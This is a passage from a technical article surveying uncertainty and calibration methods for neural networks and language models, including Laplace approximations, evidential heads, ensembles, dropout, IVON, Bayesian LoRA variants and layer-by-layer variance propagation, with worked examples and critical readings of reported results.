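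Venn-Abers prediction is a related method that gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The developer fits an isotonic curve to the held-out data plus the new input twice, labelling the input "no" the first time and "yes" the second. If both curves group the input with nine held-out examples, six of them "yes", the two fits give probabilities of 6/10 and 7/10. On exchangeable data, the probability from the fit with the true label is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which fit that is. If the group had 99 held-out examples, 66 of them "yes", the probabilities would be 0.66 and 0.67, so the ambiguity would hardly matter. A shift in the data breaks the calibration guarantee for this method as well.

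### Replacing the last layer

Another option is to give the last layer its own uncertainty, so that different inputs get different corrections. Last-layer Laplace does this by treating the weights of that layer as random and leaving the rest of the network fixed. With two classes, let φ be the features that enter the layer and w its trained weights. The method approximates the weight posterior by a Gaussian with mean w and covariance C, where

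C⁻¹ = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the model's probability of "yes" for example i, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Directions in which many training features point get a small variance. The score of a new input has mean m = wᵀφ and variance v = φᵀCφ, and its probability of "yes" is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

In the earlier example of a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, an input of 3 gives m = 3 and v = 9. The formula gives 0.80, close to the exact 0.81 and well below the 0.95 from the mean weight alone. In effect, the method divides this input's score by a temperature of 2.1. The temperature differs between inputs, so the method can change how they rank by confidence, even with two classes.

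With many classes, the full covariance is again too large to store, so developers approximate it. For 768 features and 1,000 classes, it would take up more than 2 TB.

Evidential heads replace the softmax with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The head gives each class a positive number αₖ, and these numbers define the distribution. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the αs. A larger α₀ means less uncertainty about the probabilities. For example, α values of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.8, but the standard deviation around it is 0.12 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The head is meant to provide in a single pass the kind of information that disagreement among ten fine-tuned copies provides.

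A pre-trained network has no such head, and its usual loss doesn't determine α₀. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, prove that cross-entropy can approach zero while α₀ either stays bounded or grows without limit. Their method adds a small network that reads the last hidden features and produces a distribution over a positive multiplier a. It draws several values of a, multiplies the frozen model's scores by each, and computes

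αₖ = log(1 + exp(a·zₖ)) + b

before averaging the resulting probabilities. With scores of 3, 1 and 0 and b = 1, a multiplier of 1 gives α₀ ≈ 8 and a top probability of 0.50. A multiplier of 10 gives α₀ ≈ 44 and a top probability of 0.71. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy is preserved.

Chun and colleagues tested the method on two convolutional image classifiers and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Like AURC, AUPR doesn't measure calibration. On RACE, a reading test, Llama's AUPR was 97.6% with the method and 97.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same adaptation data. On OBQA, a set of science questions, the method's AUPR was practically equal to that of dropout with repeated passes.

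The gains on ImageNet look much larger, but the baselines had problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the adaptation images left the model with 46% accuracy, compared with 80% for the new method. The Laplace baseline's reported AUPR of 0.13% is impossible at its reported accuracy of 70%, because even the worst ordering of its answers would score about 48%. A fairer comparison is with two scaling methods that also preserve accuracy, one of which uses a single fixed multiplier. Both were slightly better than the new method at ranking right answers above wrong ones on ImageNet, but much worse at separating ImageNet from unfamiliar images. This comparison does not quite test ordinary temperature scaling, because Chun and colleagues trained both scaling methods with the evidential loss.

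It is also unclear what α₀ measures. For every example, the method's training target sets α to 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for each other class, so the developer chooses the amount of evidence in advance. The supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* acknowledges recent arguments that such training doesn't guarantee a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty, and describes the method's benefits as largely empirical.

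### Feature collapse

All these heads depend on the features they receive. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and its final features record only the shape of the ears and the length of the snout. A fox might get the same features as some of the cats. If h is the frozen stack, x the fox and x′ a cat with the same features, then h(x) = h(x′), so g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for every head g. Whether the head returns a probability, a variance or a Dirichlet distribution, it returns the same one for both animals. This problem is called feature collapse.

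Training encourages a classifier to map different inputs to the same vector, because keeping details that don't help predict the label doesn't improve its predictions. Real networks rarely produce exactly the same vector for two inputs, but a difference that is tiny compared with the normal variation within a class, such as cats, is still hard for the output head to use.

Lehmann and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in their frozen encoders. They measured how much each encoder's features for a set of images changed when the images were corrupted. The features of encoders pre-trained on Earth imagery changed less than those of encoders pre-trained on ordinary photographs, yet they lost just as much information about the labels, and the encoders became more overconfident. A classifier can't lower its confidence in response to a change that the features don't reflect. The evidence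 is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is designed to prevent collapse during training. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features, and limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Suppose a block computes u + f(u), and the limit keeps the change in f(u) to at most c times the change in u, with c below 1. Two inputs a distance D apart then produce outputs between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart, so the block can't merge them.

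These bounds weaken quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks allow the distance to shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow almost 58-fold. The constraint also makes the network keep differences irrelevant to the task. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, argue that preserving distances helps when they carry information about the labels and hinders learning when they don't. In their tests on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy when they removed training images at random but lowered it when they made the classes severely unbalanced.

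Their alternative, TULIP, reads intermediate layers before later ones can discard the information. It attaches small classifiers with approximate Gaussian process outputs at several depths and combines their uncertainty scores in a weighted sum. The main network still supplies the answer. To choose the weights without labels, the method counts how often successive classifiers disagree on each held-out image and treats the images with many disagreements as uncertain. It then fits a logistic regression that uses the individual scores to predict which images are in that group.

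The table shows the accuracy of three methods on CIFAR-10, followed by how well their uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN images (AUROC).

| Network | Standard | SNGP | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.5%, 0.927 | 95.0%, 0.976 | 94.9%, 0.946 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.9%, 0.928 | 90.5%, 0.847 | 94.2%, 0.945 |

SNGP performed best in the shallower network, but its accuracy and detection both got worse in the deeper one. TULIP was more stable and needed about 50% more memory than the standard network. It can also be applied to a network that is already trained, and on a frozen ImageNet classifier it raised the AUROC for detecting corrupted images from 0.867 to 0.885. Benkert and colleagues prove that some weighted combination of layers preserves distances if the first layer doesn't collapse, but they don't prove that their fitting procedure finds it. All of these networks were convolutional,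 so the results don't establish how well the method would work in a transformer.

Adding a Gaussian process to frozen features without preserving distances has had mixed results. In the satellite tests, such a head roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether that trade is worthwhile could depend on how often a system has to process cloudy images.

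### Uncertainty heads that transfer

A developer who uses a pre-trained model on a new task normally needs new labels to fit any of these corrections. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, tried to supply the uncertainty estimate with the model. They froze vision transformers and trained a small two-layer network, called a head, on the transformers' features, using ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. For each pair of images, the head is trained to give the one with the higher classification loss an uncertainty score at least 0.1 above the other's. Because the transformer doesn't change, its features can be stored once and reused, which cut the training time for a large vision transformer's head from 18 days to under two and a half hours on one GPU.

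They tested the head on 12 data sets it had not seen in training. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour in feature space, counted it as correct if the two images had the same class, and measured whether the head gave wrong matches higher uncertainty. The head generalized well to 11 of the 12 sets. Its best AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.76, not far below the 0.79 on its training data set (chance is 0.5). Fine-grained tasks such as reading house numbers were harder.

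These scores are not calibrated, because the head learns only which image should have the higher score. A clinic would need local labels to convert a score of 0.8 into an error rate, but it could use the ranking without them to fill a fixed referral quota.

The head mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Its scores rose when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred images, covered parts of them or added noise, and were higher for images that human annotators had given several labels or none. But the scores had similar distributions on familiar and unfamiliar data sets and showed no sign of epistemic uncertainty. A sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training data could therefore get a low uncertainty score even if the model misidentifies it.

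## Running the stack with many sets of weights

A head on a frozen network can only use the features that one set of weights produces, so it can't show that another set that fits the training data equally well would have led to a different answer. Running the whole stack several times with different weights can reveal this, because the runs then give different answers. The main drawback is that ten runs take roughly ten times as much computation as one.

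### Sampling as propagation

Sampling approximates the integral over the weight posterior with M sets of weights:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

Each θₘ is a random draw from a distribution q(θ) that approximates the posterior. A draw fixes every weight for one complete pass, so no operation in a block needs a special formula to propagate uncertainty. Each run also preserves the correlations between layers, as with the noisy copies of a photograph.

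The answer can still be wrong if q is a poor approximation. Many approximations store a separate variance for each weight and draw the weights independently. In the earlier example, where the data establish only that w₂w₁ = 1, independent draws would also produce mismatched pairs such as (2, 2). More draws don't help, because they only give a more precise average over the wrong distribution.

Using few draws adds random error. For a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the exact probability of "yes" at an input of 3 was 0.81. The probability from one draw has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Averaging M draws divides that standard deviation by √M, reducing it to 0.14 for four draws, 0.09 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred.

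### Where to average

Suppose two draws give a yes-or-no question scores of 6 and −2 in favour of "yes". The corresponding probabilities are 0.998 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. Averaging the scores instead gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

The Bayesian formula averages probabilities, whereas averaging scores amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each class and rescaling them to sum to one. Two draws that both give a score of 2 also lead to a probability of 0.88, so the averaged score doesn't distinguish agreement from strong disagreement.

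Averaged probabilities can hide disagreement. The ten fine-tuned copies averaged 0.5 both when they all gave 0.5 and when half gave 0.9 and half gave 0.1. A common way to separate these cases is to subtract the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The difference, called mutual information, is 0 when the copies all give 0.5 and 0.37 nats when they split.

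### Dropout at test time

Dropout is a training technique that sets each feature to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p to keep the mean the same. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, it stays on, and the model processes each input several times. Zeroing a feature has the same effect as zeroing the weights that multiply it, so each random pattern of zeros amounts to a different set of weights. The method needs no extra storage, and no retraining if the model was trained with dropout.

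Its weakness is that the developer largely determines how uncertain the weights are by choosing p. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a score and p is 0.1. The feature then adds 0 in a tenth of the draws and 3.33 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the same whether the model learned from a thousand examples or a million, although more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

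*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout on BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, using MNLI, sentiment classification (SST-2) and deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0). The average ECE was 10.7% without dropout. It fell to 8.9% with one version of dropout that used ten passes, and to 10.1% with another that used a uniform rate of 0.1. It rose to 11.6% with a third that used rates of 0.1 to 0.3 in different parts of the network. Whether a method beats dropout therefore depends heavily on the version used for comparison.

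Repeated runs can also show where in the stack the variance arises. Hossain and colleagues used the law of total variance to divide the output variance of two SQuAD examples among the layers. For an unanswerable question, each of the first four blocks contributed about 5% and each late block about 12.5%. The figures for an answerable question were almost identical, so in this small test the division among layers didn't indicate whether a question was answerable.

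### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. The developer runs all of them and averages their probabilities. The weights within each network were trained to work together, so an ensemble doesn't produce mismatched pairs such as (2, 2) in the example above.

To build an ensemble of pre-trained transformers, researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning, so the members may all make mistakes that come from their shared pre-training. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, an ensemble of five fine-tuned BERT models had an average ECE of 8.9%, the same as the best version of dropout. The ensemble requires five rounds of fine-tuning, five stored models and five passes per input. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it cut the ECE from 11.4% to 5.1%, but its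 accuracy was 52%, compared with 62% for a single model. The PubMedQA result comes from one run and may not be typical.

A checkpoint ensemble takes less compute to train because it uses several snapshots from one training run. It still needs a pass for each snapshot, and the snapshots tend to resemble each other more than separately trained networks do.

### Learning a variance for every weight

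Variational training looks for the distribution q that minimises

E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term is the average training loss over draws from q, and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. IVON is an optimizer that does this for large networks. It learns a mean for each weight and an estimate h of how sharply the loss curves around it. The variance of the weight is

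σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and λ is the effective sample size. A weight that the data determine closely has a large h and therefore a small variance.

In the standard setting, λ is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, Wieczorek and colleagues set it to 5 million. At the same curvature, this makes every standard deviation ten times smaller. They chose such settings to get the best AURC on validation data, so the spread of the weights is partly tuned, much like a temperature.

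Using IVON means training or fine-tuning the model with this new optimizer, which takes nearly the same computation as usual. Storing the variances alongside the weights doubles the space needed. The table shows the effect of the draws at test time for five transformers that Wieczorek and colleagues tested. Each cell gives ECE, then AURC, both in per cent. VQAv2 consists of questions about images, and NLVR2 asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images.

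| Model and task | Mean network | With temperature scaling | 2 draws | 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT (1.8M), CIFAR-10 | 6.9, 5.8 | 1.1, 5.8 | 2.8, 6.7 | 1.2, 6.1 |
| ViT-Base (86M), CIFAR-100 | 4.6, 2.4 | 2.8, 2.5 | 2.7, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.3 |
| ViLT (118M), VQAv2 | 7.7, 10.5 | 7.7, 10.5 | 2.9, 11.4 | 2.1, 10.9 |
| BEiT-3 (228M), VQAv2 | 3.8, 7.7 | 3.7, 7.7 | 2.5, 7.9 | 2.2, 7.8 |
| BEiT-3 (226M), NLVR2 | 5.9, 5.6 | 1.2, 5.6 | 4.5, 5.8 | 3.9, 5.6 |

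Four draws improved calibration for every model. They did better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 and VQAv2, but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and much worse on NLVR2. Temperature scaling also needs only one pass. It barely changed the ECE on VQAv2, perhaps because the temperature there is fitted to minimise a loss over all the candidate answers, which doesn't necessarily correct the confidence of the top one.

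The draws helped less with ranking. Two draws gave a worse AURC than the mean network in every row, partly because they also lowered accuracy. With four draws, AURC was clearly better only on CIFAR-100. But a system that can tolerate very few errors uses only its most confident answers, and sampling often improved those. With an error limit of 0.5%, four draws raised coverage from 2.4% to 10.5% for ViLT and from 39.2% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10. These gains require four passes per input, so researchers also look for formulas that approximate the average in a single pass.

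### Posteriors over low-rank adapters

Even storing one variance per weight is expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Many developers fine-tune such models with LoRA, which leaves a pre-trained matrix W unchanged and learns a low-rank addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The scale α is fixed, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. In Llama-2-7B, W can be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. At rank 9, A and B together have about 74,000. Bayesian versions of LoRA put the distribution only on A and B.

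Varying only the adapter weights makes sampling practical but limits the uncertainty that the draws can show. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained 4.48 million adapter weights for this seven-billion-parameter model. All the draws share the remaining weights, so uncertainty left over from pre-training can't appear as disagreement between them.

Laplace-LoRA, by Yang and colleagues, needs no new fine-tuning. It centres a Gaussian on a trained adapter and estimates its covariance from the curvature of the loss. A full covariance matrix for 4.48 million weights would take up about 80 TB, so the method approximates each layer's covariance with two much smaller matrices. It then usually treats the network as linear near the trained weights. If j is the gradient of a score with respect to the adapter weights and C is their covariance, the variance of the score is

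v = jᵀCj

This extends the last-layer formula φᵀCφ to weights throughout the stack. It replaces repeated passes with gradients, which are also costly to compute.

BLoB learns the means and variances together during fine-tuning, so an existing adapter must be retrained. Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA also needs new fine-tuning. It draws a random 9 × 9 matrix for each of A and B, passes it through a learned transformation that allows non-Gaussian distributions, and expands it to full size with learned projections and added noise. This adds 0.42 million parameters and about 23% to the training time.

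The next table gives average ECE in per cent for Llama-2-7B, from Lin and colleagues' comparison. The familiar data are six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, with a separate adapter for each. For the shifted data, they trained on OBQA and tested on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The last column compares inference time with that of a plain adapter.

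| Method | Familiar | Shifted | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 18.0 | 35.5 | 1× |
| Dropout, 4 draws | 17.3 | 35.0 | 4× |
| Ensemble of 3 checkpoints | 15.2 | 30.7 | 3× |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 18.2 | about 1× |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4 | 34.3 | 1.9× |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapters | 4.8 | 17.2 | 4.4× |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 5.1 | 19.2 | 6.3× with 4 draws |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 5.0 | 15.2 | 2.8× |

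Dropout barely helped. Temperature scaling removed about two-thirds of the error on familiar data, and the Bayesian adapters lowered it by only another one or two percentage points. The largest reduction Lin and colleagues report for their method, 84%, was on a single data set, where the ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Averaged over all six data sets, Laplace-LoRA did slightly better than their method.

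The results on shifted data appear to be better evidence for uncertainty inside the stack. Applying Laplace to only the last layer left the calibration error almost as high as with no correction, while applying it to all the adapters halved it. However, the last-layer ECE and NLL are hard to reconcile. On the engineering questions, the ECE was 39.7%, but the NLL was 1.27, the same as for the full version and better than the 1.39 from guessing evenly among four answers. Temperature scaling also roughly halved the calibration error, without any uncertainty inside the stack.

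Other details make small differences in the table unreliable. Temperature scaling can't change an answer, but accuracy on the engineering questions is 44.4% with it and 41.2% without it, so the two rows must come from different runs. Lin and colleagues also used label smoothing, which lowers confidence by itself. They say all the methods shared the same settings, yet the plain adapter's 68% accuracy and 30.8% ECE on one data set suggest an average confidence near 99%, higher than label smoothing would normally allow. If the plain adapter was trained without label smoothing, part of the advantage over it comes from label smoothing rather than sampling.

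Restricting an adapter can improve calibration even without a posterior over the weights. Trojan and Gebala used a second network to generate the adapters for RoBERTa. Their best-calibrated version kept the A matrices fixed at random values, which somewhat reduced performance on the task. A fair test of weight sampling should therefore compare it with an equally restricted adapter that has a single set of weights.

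Larger models show the same trend as Llama. On mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B from 12.2% to 5.8% and that of Qwen3-30B from 9.0% to 6.3%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 10.7% and 8.9%. In language modelling on Wikipedia text, the ECE was already low, and two draws reduced it only from 1.48% to 1.41%.

Developers can also add uncertainty to an adapter after training. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) searches for the largest acceptable weight variance within a simple family of Gaussians. Shi, Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to variational training with a penalty for distance from the prior. They report better uncertainty estimates than those from existing methods. Like temperature scaling, the method needs only a search after training, but the same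 weight variance can affect the model's confidence differently on different inputs.

Several newer methods change which part of the adapter is random. *BaRA* (2026) describes ScalaBL, which samples in an even smaller space, and a 2025 method by Rahmati and colleagues that adapts the uncertainty to each input. BaRA itself varies the adapter's rank with the input. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) puts the distribution on which of the r components are active, to avoid the overhead of a posterior over every adapter weight.

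*BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to the adapter matrix A, with a size that depends on the input. The mean output is the same as an ordinary adapter's, so a developer can merge the mean weights into the model and run it without extra computation. But merging leaves a single set of weights, so the developer can no longer measure how much the draws disagree.

### Using dropout to change attention

Most sampling methods use the spread between runs only after the last block. UAT-LITE instead uses the variability from dropout to change attention during the runs. Hossain and colleagues intend this to reduce the influence of unstable tokens. The method works on a fine-tuned model without retraining.

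For each token, it measures the standard deviation of every embedding entry across the passes and averages these to get an uncertainty U. It then rescales the attention score eₜₛ, which determines how much token t attends to token s:

ẽₜₛ = eₜₛ · exp(−λuₜₛ)

Here λ is the penalty strength, set to 0.5. Each pass uses the standard deviations from earlier passes. A standard deviation requires at least two values, so the first two of the ten passes are ordinary dropout passes. The method averages the scores of all ten passes before applying softmax, which hides disagreement between passes, as described above.

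In the default form, uₜₛ is the uncertainty of the query token t. The factor exp(−λU(xₜ)) is then the same for every token that t attends to, so it acts as temperature scaling on that row of attention scores. Suppose the scores are 3, 1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If U is 1, the factor is 0.61 and the weights become 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. The order is unchanged, and an unstable token loses weight only if it already had a high score.

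Another form uses the uncertainty of the key token s, so the factor can differ between tokens. But multiplying a negative score by a factor below 1 moves it closer to zero, which raises the token's weight. With scores of 1 and −2, the lower-scoring token has a weight of 0.05. If only that token is uncertain and its factor is 0.61, its score becomes −1.21 and its weight doubles to 0.10.

Hossain and colleagues describe the factor as equivalent to subtracting λu from the logarithm of the score. But that logarithm doesn't exist for a negative score, and softmax uses the score itself. Subtracting λu from the score would reduce an uncertain key token's weight relative to the others, whether the score is positive or negative. In the default form, it would have no effect, because subtracting the same amount from every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output.

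It is also doubtful that U measures epistemic uncertainty. With a dropout rate of 0.1, an embedding entry z has a standard deviation of |z|/3, so U should be one third of the average absolute value of the entries. In BERT, that average depends only on the token and its position, not on the rest of the sentence. Rescaling all the embeddings shouldn't change which tokens have the highest U, but when Hossain and colleagues tried it, the rank correlation between the old and new values was only 0.10 to 0.23. Much of the difference between tokens may therefore be sampling noise. U had a rank correlation of 0.37 with output entropy on MNLI, but close to zero on SQuAD.

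The calibration results, given as ECE in per cent, are modest:

| Method | SQuAD | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 16.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Plain dropout, 10 passes | 16.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| UAT-LITE and temperature scaling | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

UAT-LITE lowered the average error by about 10%, although the paper's abstract reports about 20%. Only MNLI improved by that much, and SST-2 got worse. Plain dropout with the same number of passes was better on all three tasks. But when plain dropout used the same dropout rates as UAT-LITE, its average error was higher, at 11.6%, so changing the attention may help at those rates. In a separate single-run test, UAT-LITE raised the ECE of BERT-large from 15.2% to 17.2%.

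The method is also slow. A batch of 32 texts took 1,427 milliseconds instead of 63, or 22.7 times as long, while temperature scaling added less than a millisecond. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend it for offline work or for selected high-risk inputs.

The UAT-LITE paper presents its method as a complement to temperature scaling, because UAT-LITE changes how the model combines evidence while temperature scaling corrects the final probabilities. The two can be used together, but the combination was no better on average than temperature scaling alone. It would still be worthwhile if it ranked answers better, since temperature scaling hardly changes the ranking.

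The selective-prediction results give little support for this. UAT-LITE's AURC was 14.8% on MNLI, compared with 14.5% for the unmodified model, and 31.8% on SQuAD, compared with 31.9%. It was worse on three of the four data sets that differed from the training data, and equal on the fourth.

Hossain and colleagues also point out that UAT-LITE keeps more answers than temperature scaling at a fixed confidence threshold. On SQuAD, 41% of UAT-LITE's answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with none under temperature scaling. But only 70% of those answers were right, so UAT-LITE was overconfident on them.

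On HANS, a test in which shallow cues often make it seem that one sentence follows from another, UAT-LITE raised accuracy in one category only from 47.5% to 48.1%. Accuracy rose from 34% to 56% on the cases in that category where the second sentence doesn't follow, but mostly because the model had become more likely to answer "does not follow". It lost almost as many correct answers on the cases where the second sentence does follow.

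## Computing means and variances layer by layer

Averaging over four sets of weights takes four passes through the model. Variance propagation is meant to approximate such an average in one pass by giving every feature a mean and a variance. Each layer uses formulas to calculate the means and variances of its outputs from those of its inputs. Most of the formulas are approximations, so the method is worth using only if the final confidence is still better than that of a single ordinary pass.

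### One block, step by step

Suppose a model has a mean and a variance for every weight, as IVON provides. The input has no variance, so uncertainty first appears when a linear layer multiplies it by uncertain weights. For one weight w, one input x and a bias b, the output y = wx + b has mean and variance

μ_y = μ_w μ_x + μ_b

v_y = (v_w + μ_w²)v_x + v_w μ_x² + v_b

If a weight deeper in the network has mean 2 and variance 0.1, its input has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and there is no bias, then the output has mean 2 and variance 2.15. Of that variance, 2 comes from the uncertain input, 0.1 from the uncertain weight and 0.05 from the product of their variances. The formulas work for any distributions if the weight and the input are independent. A layer with many inputs adds up their contributions, which also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated.

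The activation function g is harder. The simplest approach, linearization, replaces g with its tangent at the mean of the input:

μ_y = g(μ_x)

v_y = g′(μ_x)² v_x

For an input with mean −1 and variance 1, ReLU is flat at the mean, so linearization gives an output with mean 0 and variance 0. But the input is positive with probability 0.16, and ReLU lets those values through. If the input is Gaussian, the exact formulas are

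μ_y = μ_x Φ(μ_x/σ) + σ φ(μ_x/σ)

v_y = v_x Φ(μ_x/σ) + μ_y(μ_x − μ_y)

where σ is the standard deviation of the input, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. They give a mean of 0.083 and a variance of 0.068. Linearization can also make the variance too large. For an input with mean 1 and variance 1, it leaves both numbers at 1, while the exact values are 1.08 and 0.75.

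In layer normalization, the divisor s is the standard deviation of a vector's entries. Wieczorek and colleagues replace s² with its expected value. If the vector has D entries with means μ and average variance v̄, this is

E[s²] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)v̄

The divisor is then a constant, so the rule for linear layers gives the means and variances. For example, if four features have means of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and each has a variance of 1, the means alone give s² = 1, and the variances raise its expected value to 1.75. Dividing by the square root of 1.75 shrinks the output means from ±1 to ±0.76 and gives each output a variance of 0.43. For independent Gaussian features, the true values are ±0.77 and 0.41, so the approximation is good even with four features.

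The linearized version ignores the variance when it calculates the divisor, and gives means of size 1 with a variance of 0.75. That is impossible, because normalization makes the squares of the entries average 1, and these numbers imply an average of 1.75. (The main text of Wieczorek and colleagues' paper describes linearization as underestimating this variance, but a caption in the appendix describes it as overestimating it, which fits the example.)

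For attention, current methods compute the attention weights from the means alone, so only the values carry variance. If a token attends to token s with weight aₛ, and that token's value has mean μₛ and variance vₛ, the output has

μ_y = Σₛ aₛ μₛ

v_y = Σₛ aₛ² vₛ

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two values that each have a variance of 1, the output variance is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. This assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, although all tokens share the same value weights. Skip connections add the means and the variances, and adding the variances assumes that each branch's output is independent of its input.

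After the last block, every class has a score with a mean and a variance. The model can draw many sets of scores from these distributions, apply softmax to each set and average the probabilities. This takes very little compute because it repeats only the last step.

### Where the rules come from

Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, used such rules to train networks with hidden random variables. For each training example, they approximated the unknown inputs of the hidden units by independent Gaussians. To improve the approximation, they needed the mean and variance of a unit's output for a Gaussian input, and they gave formulas for several types of unit, including the rectified units now called ReLU. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Unsupervised Variational Bayesian Learning of Nonlinear Models*, kept linearization but based it on several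 points per unit instead of just the mean, which made it accurate for larger variances.

The rules can also carry noise in the input through a network with fixed weights. If the weight in the first example is exactly 2, the output variance is 4 × 0.5 = 2, all of it from the input. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind by Petersen and colleagues, which uses linearization and works for stable distributions. A family of distributions is stable if adding independent members, or multiplying them by constants, gives another member of the family. Gaussian and Cauchy distributions are both stable, though Cauchy distributions produce far more extreme values. A linearized network only multiplies and adds, so its output stays in the same family as its input.

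Petersen and colleagues also proved that linearization gives the best Gaussian approximation to the output of a single ReLU in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any event. This is consistent with the ReLU example because it uses a different standard. With mean −1 and variance 1, the output is exactly zero 84% of the time. Linearization puts all the probability on zero, so its total variation distance from the true output is 16%. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance assigns no probability to exactly zero, so its distance is at least 84%. Inside a network, the correct mean and variance are usually more useful, because the next layer adds up many outputs and small errors in their means can accumulate.

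Input noise can also show which parts of an image a classifier depends on. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digits 0, 6 and 8 apart, then searched for the most noise they could add to each pixel without raising the loss much. The network was most sensitive to the middle of the image for 0 and 8, and to the upper right for 6, which are the places where the three digits differ.

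Kuang and Lin's exact formulas remove some of the independence assumptions. They include the covariances between features and between a layer's input and its output, so they also work for simple skip connections. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of x + ReLU(x) is 2.34, whereas treating the two terms as independent gives 1.34.

Kuang and Lin also prove that the error of the exact formulas falls faster than that of linearization as the input variance shrinks. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, halving a small input variance roughly halves the error of linearization but cuts the error of the exact formulas to about a quarter. They tested both methods on random networks by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. With large input variances, the divergence for linearization was typically 340 times that for the exact formulas.

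Kuang and Lin point out that good predictions don't prove a propagation rule is accurate, because training can adjust the weights to compensate for the rule's errors. They therefore trained their Bayesian networks with sampling, then compared each rule with samples from the same trained network. Exact moments came closest to the samples on the two data sets they highlight. These networks had only one hidden layer, though, and the method needs full covariance matrices, which are too large for a transformer.

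### Streamlining

Li and colleagues extended variance propagation to transformers with a method usually called Streamlining. It starts from a distribution over the weights, which can come from IVON or a Laplace approximation, and linearizes the activation functions and layer normalization.

With linearization, each layer's mean output is the output it would compute from its mean input with its weights at their means. Every layer, starting with the first, therefore produces the same mean features as the mean network, the single network with every weight at its mean. The variances change from layer to layer, but they never affect the means. Even if the weights of an early layer are very uncertain for some input, later layers compute the same mean features as they would if those weights were certain.

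The variances matter only at the output. Suppose a yes-or-no model gives one input a score of 3 with variance 9, and another a score of 2 with almost no variance. The mean network is more confident about the first input (0.95 versus 0.88). The approximation from last-layer Laplace lowers the confidence for that input to 0.80, which reverses the order. Streamlining can therefore, in principle, change how inputs rank by confidence.

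Wieczorek and colleagues tested Streamlining on six combinations of model and data set and found that it hardly improved the ranking of predictions by confidence. The average AURC was 6.39% for both Streamlining and the mean network. They attribute this to Streamlining's use of a single factor to scale the variances of all the final scores, which can't change the order of those variances. This explanation is incomplete, since confidence depends on the score as well as its variance, but it is consistent with the measurements.

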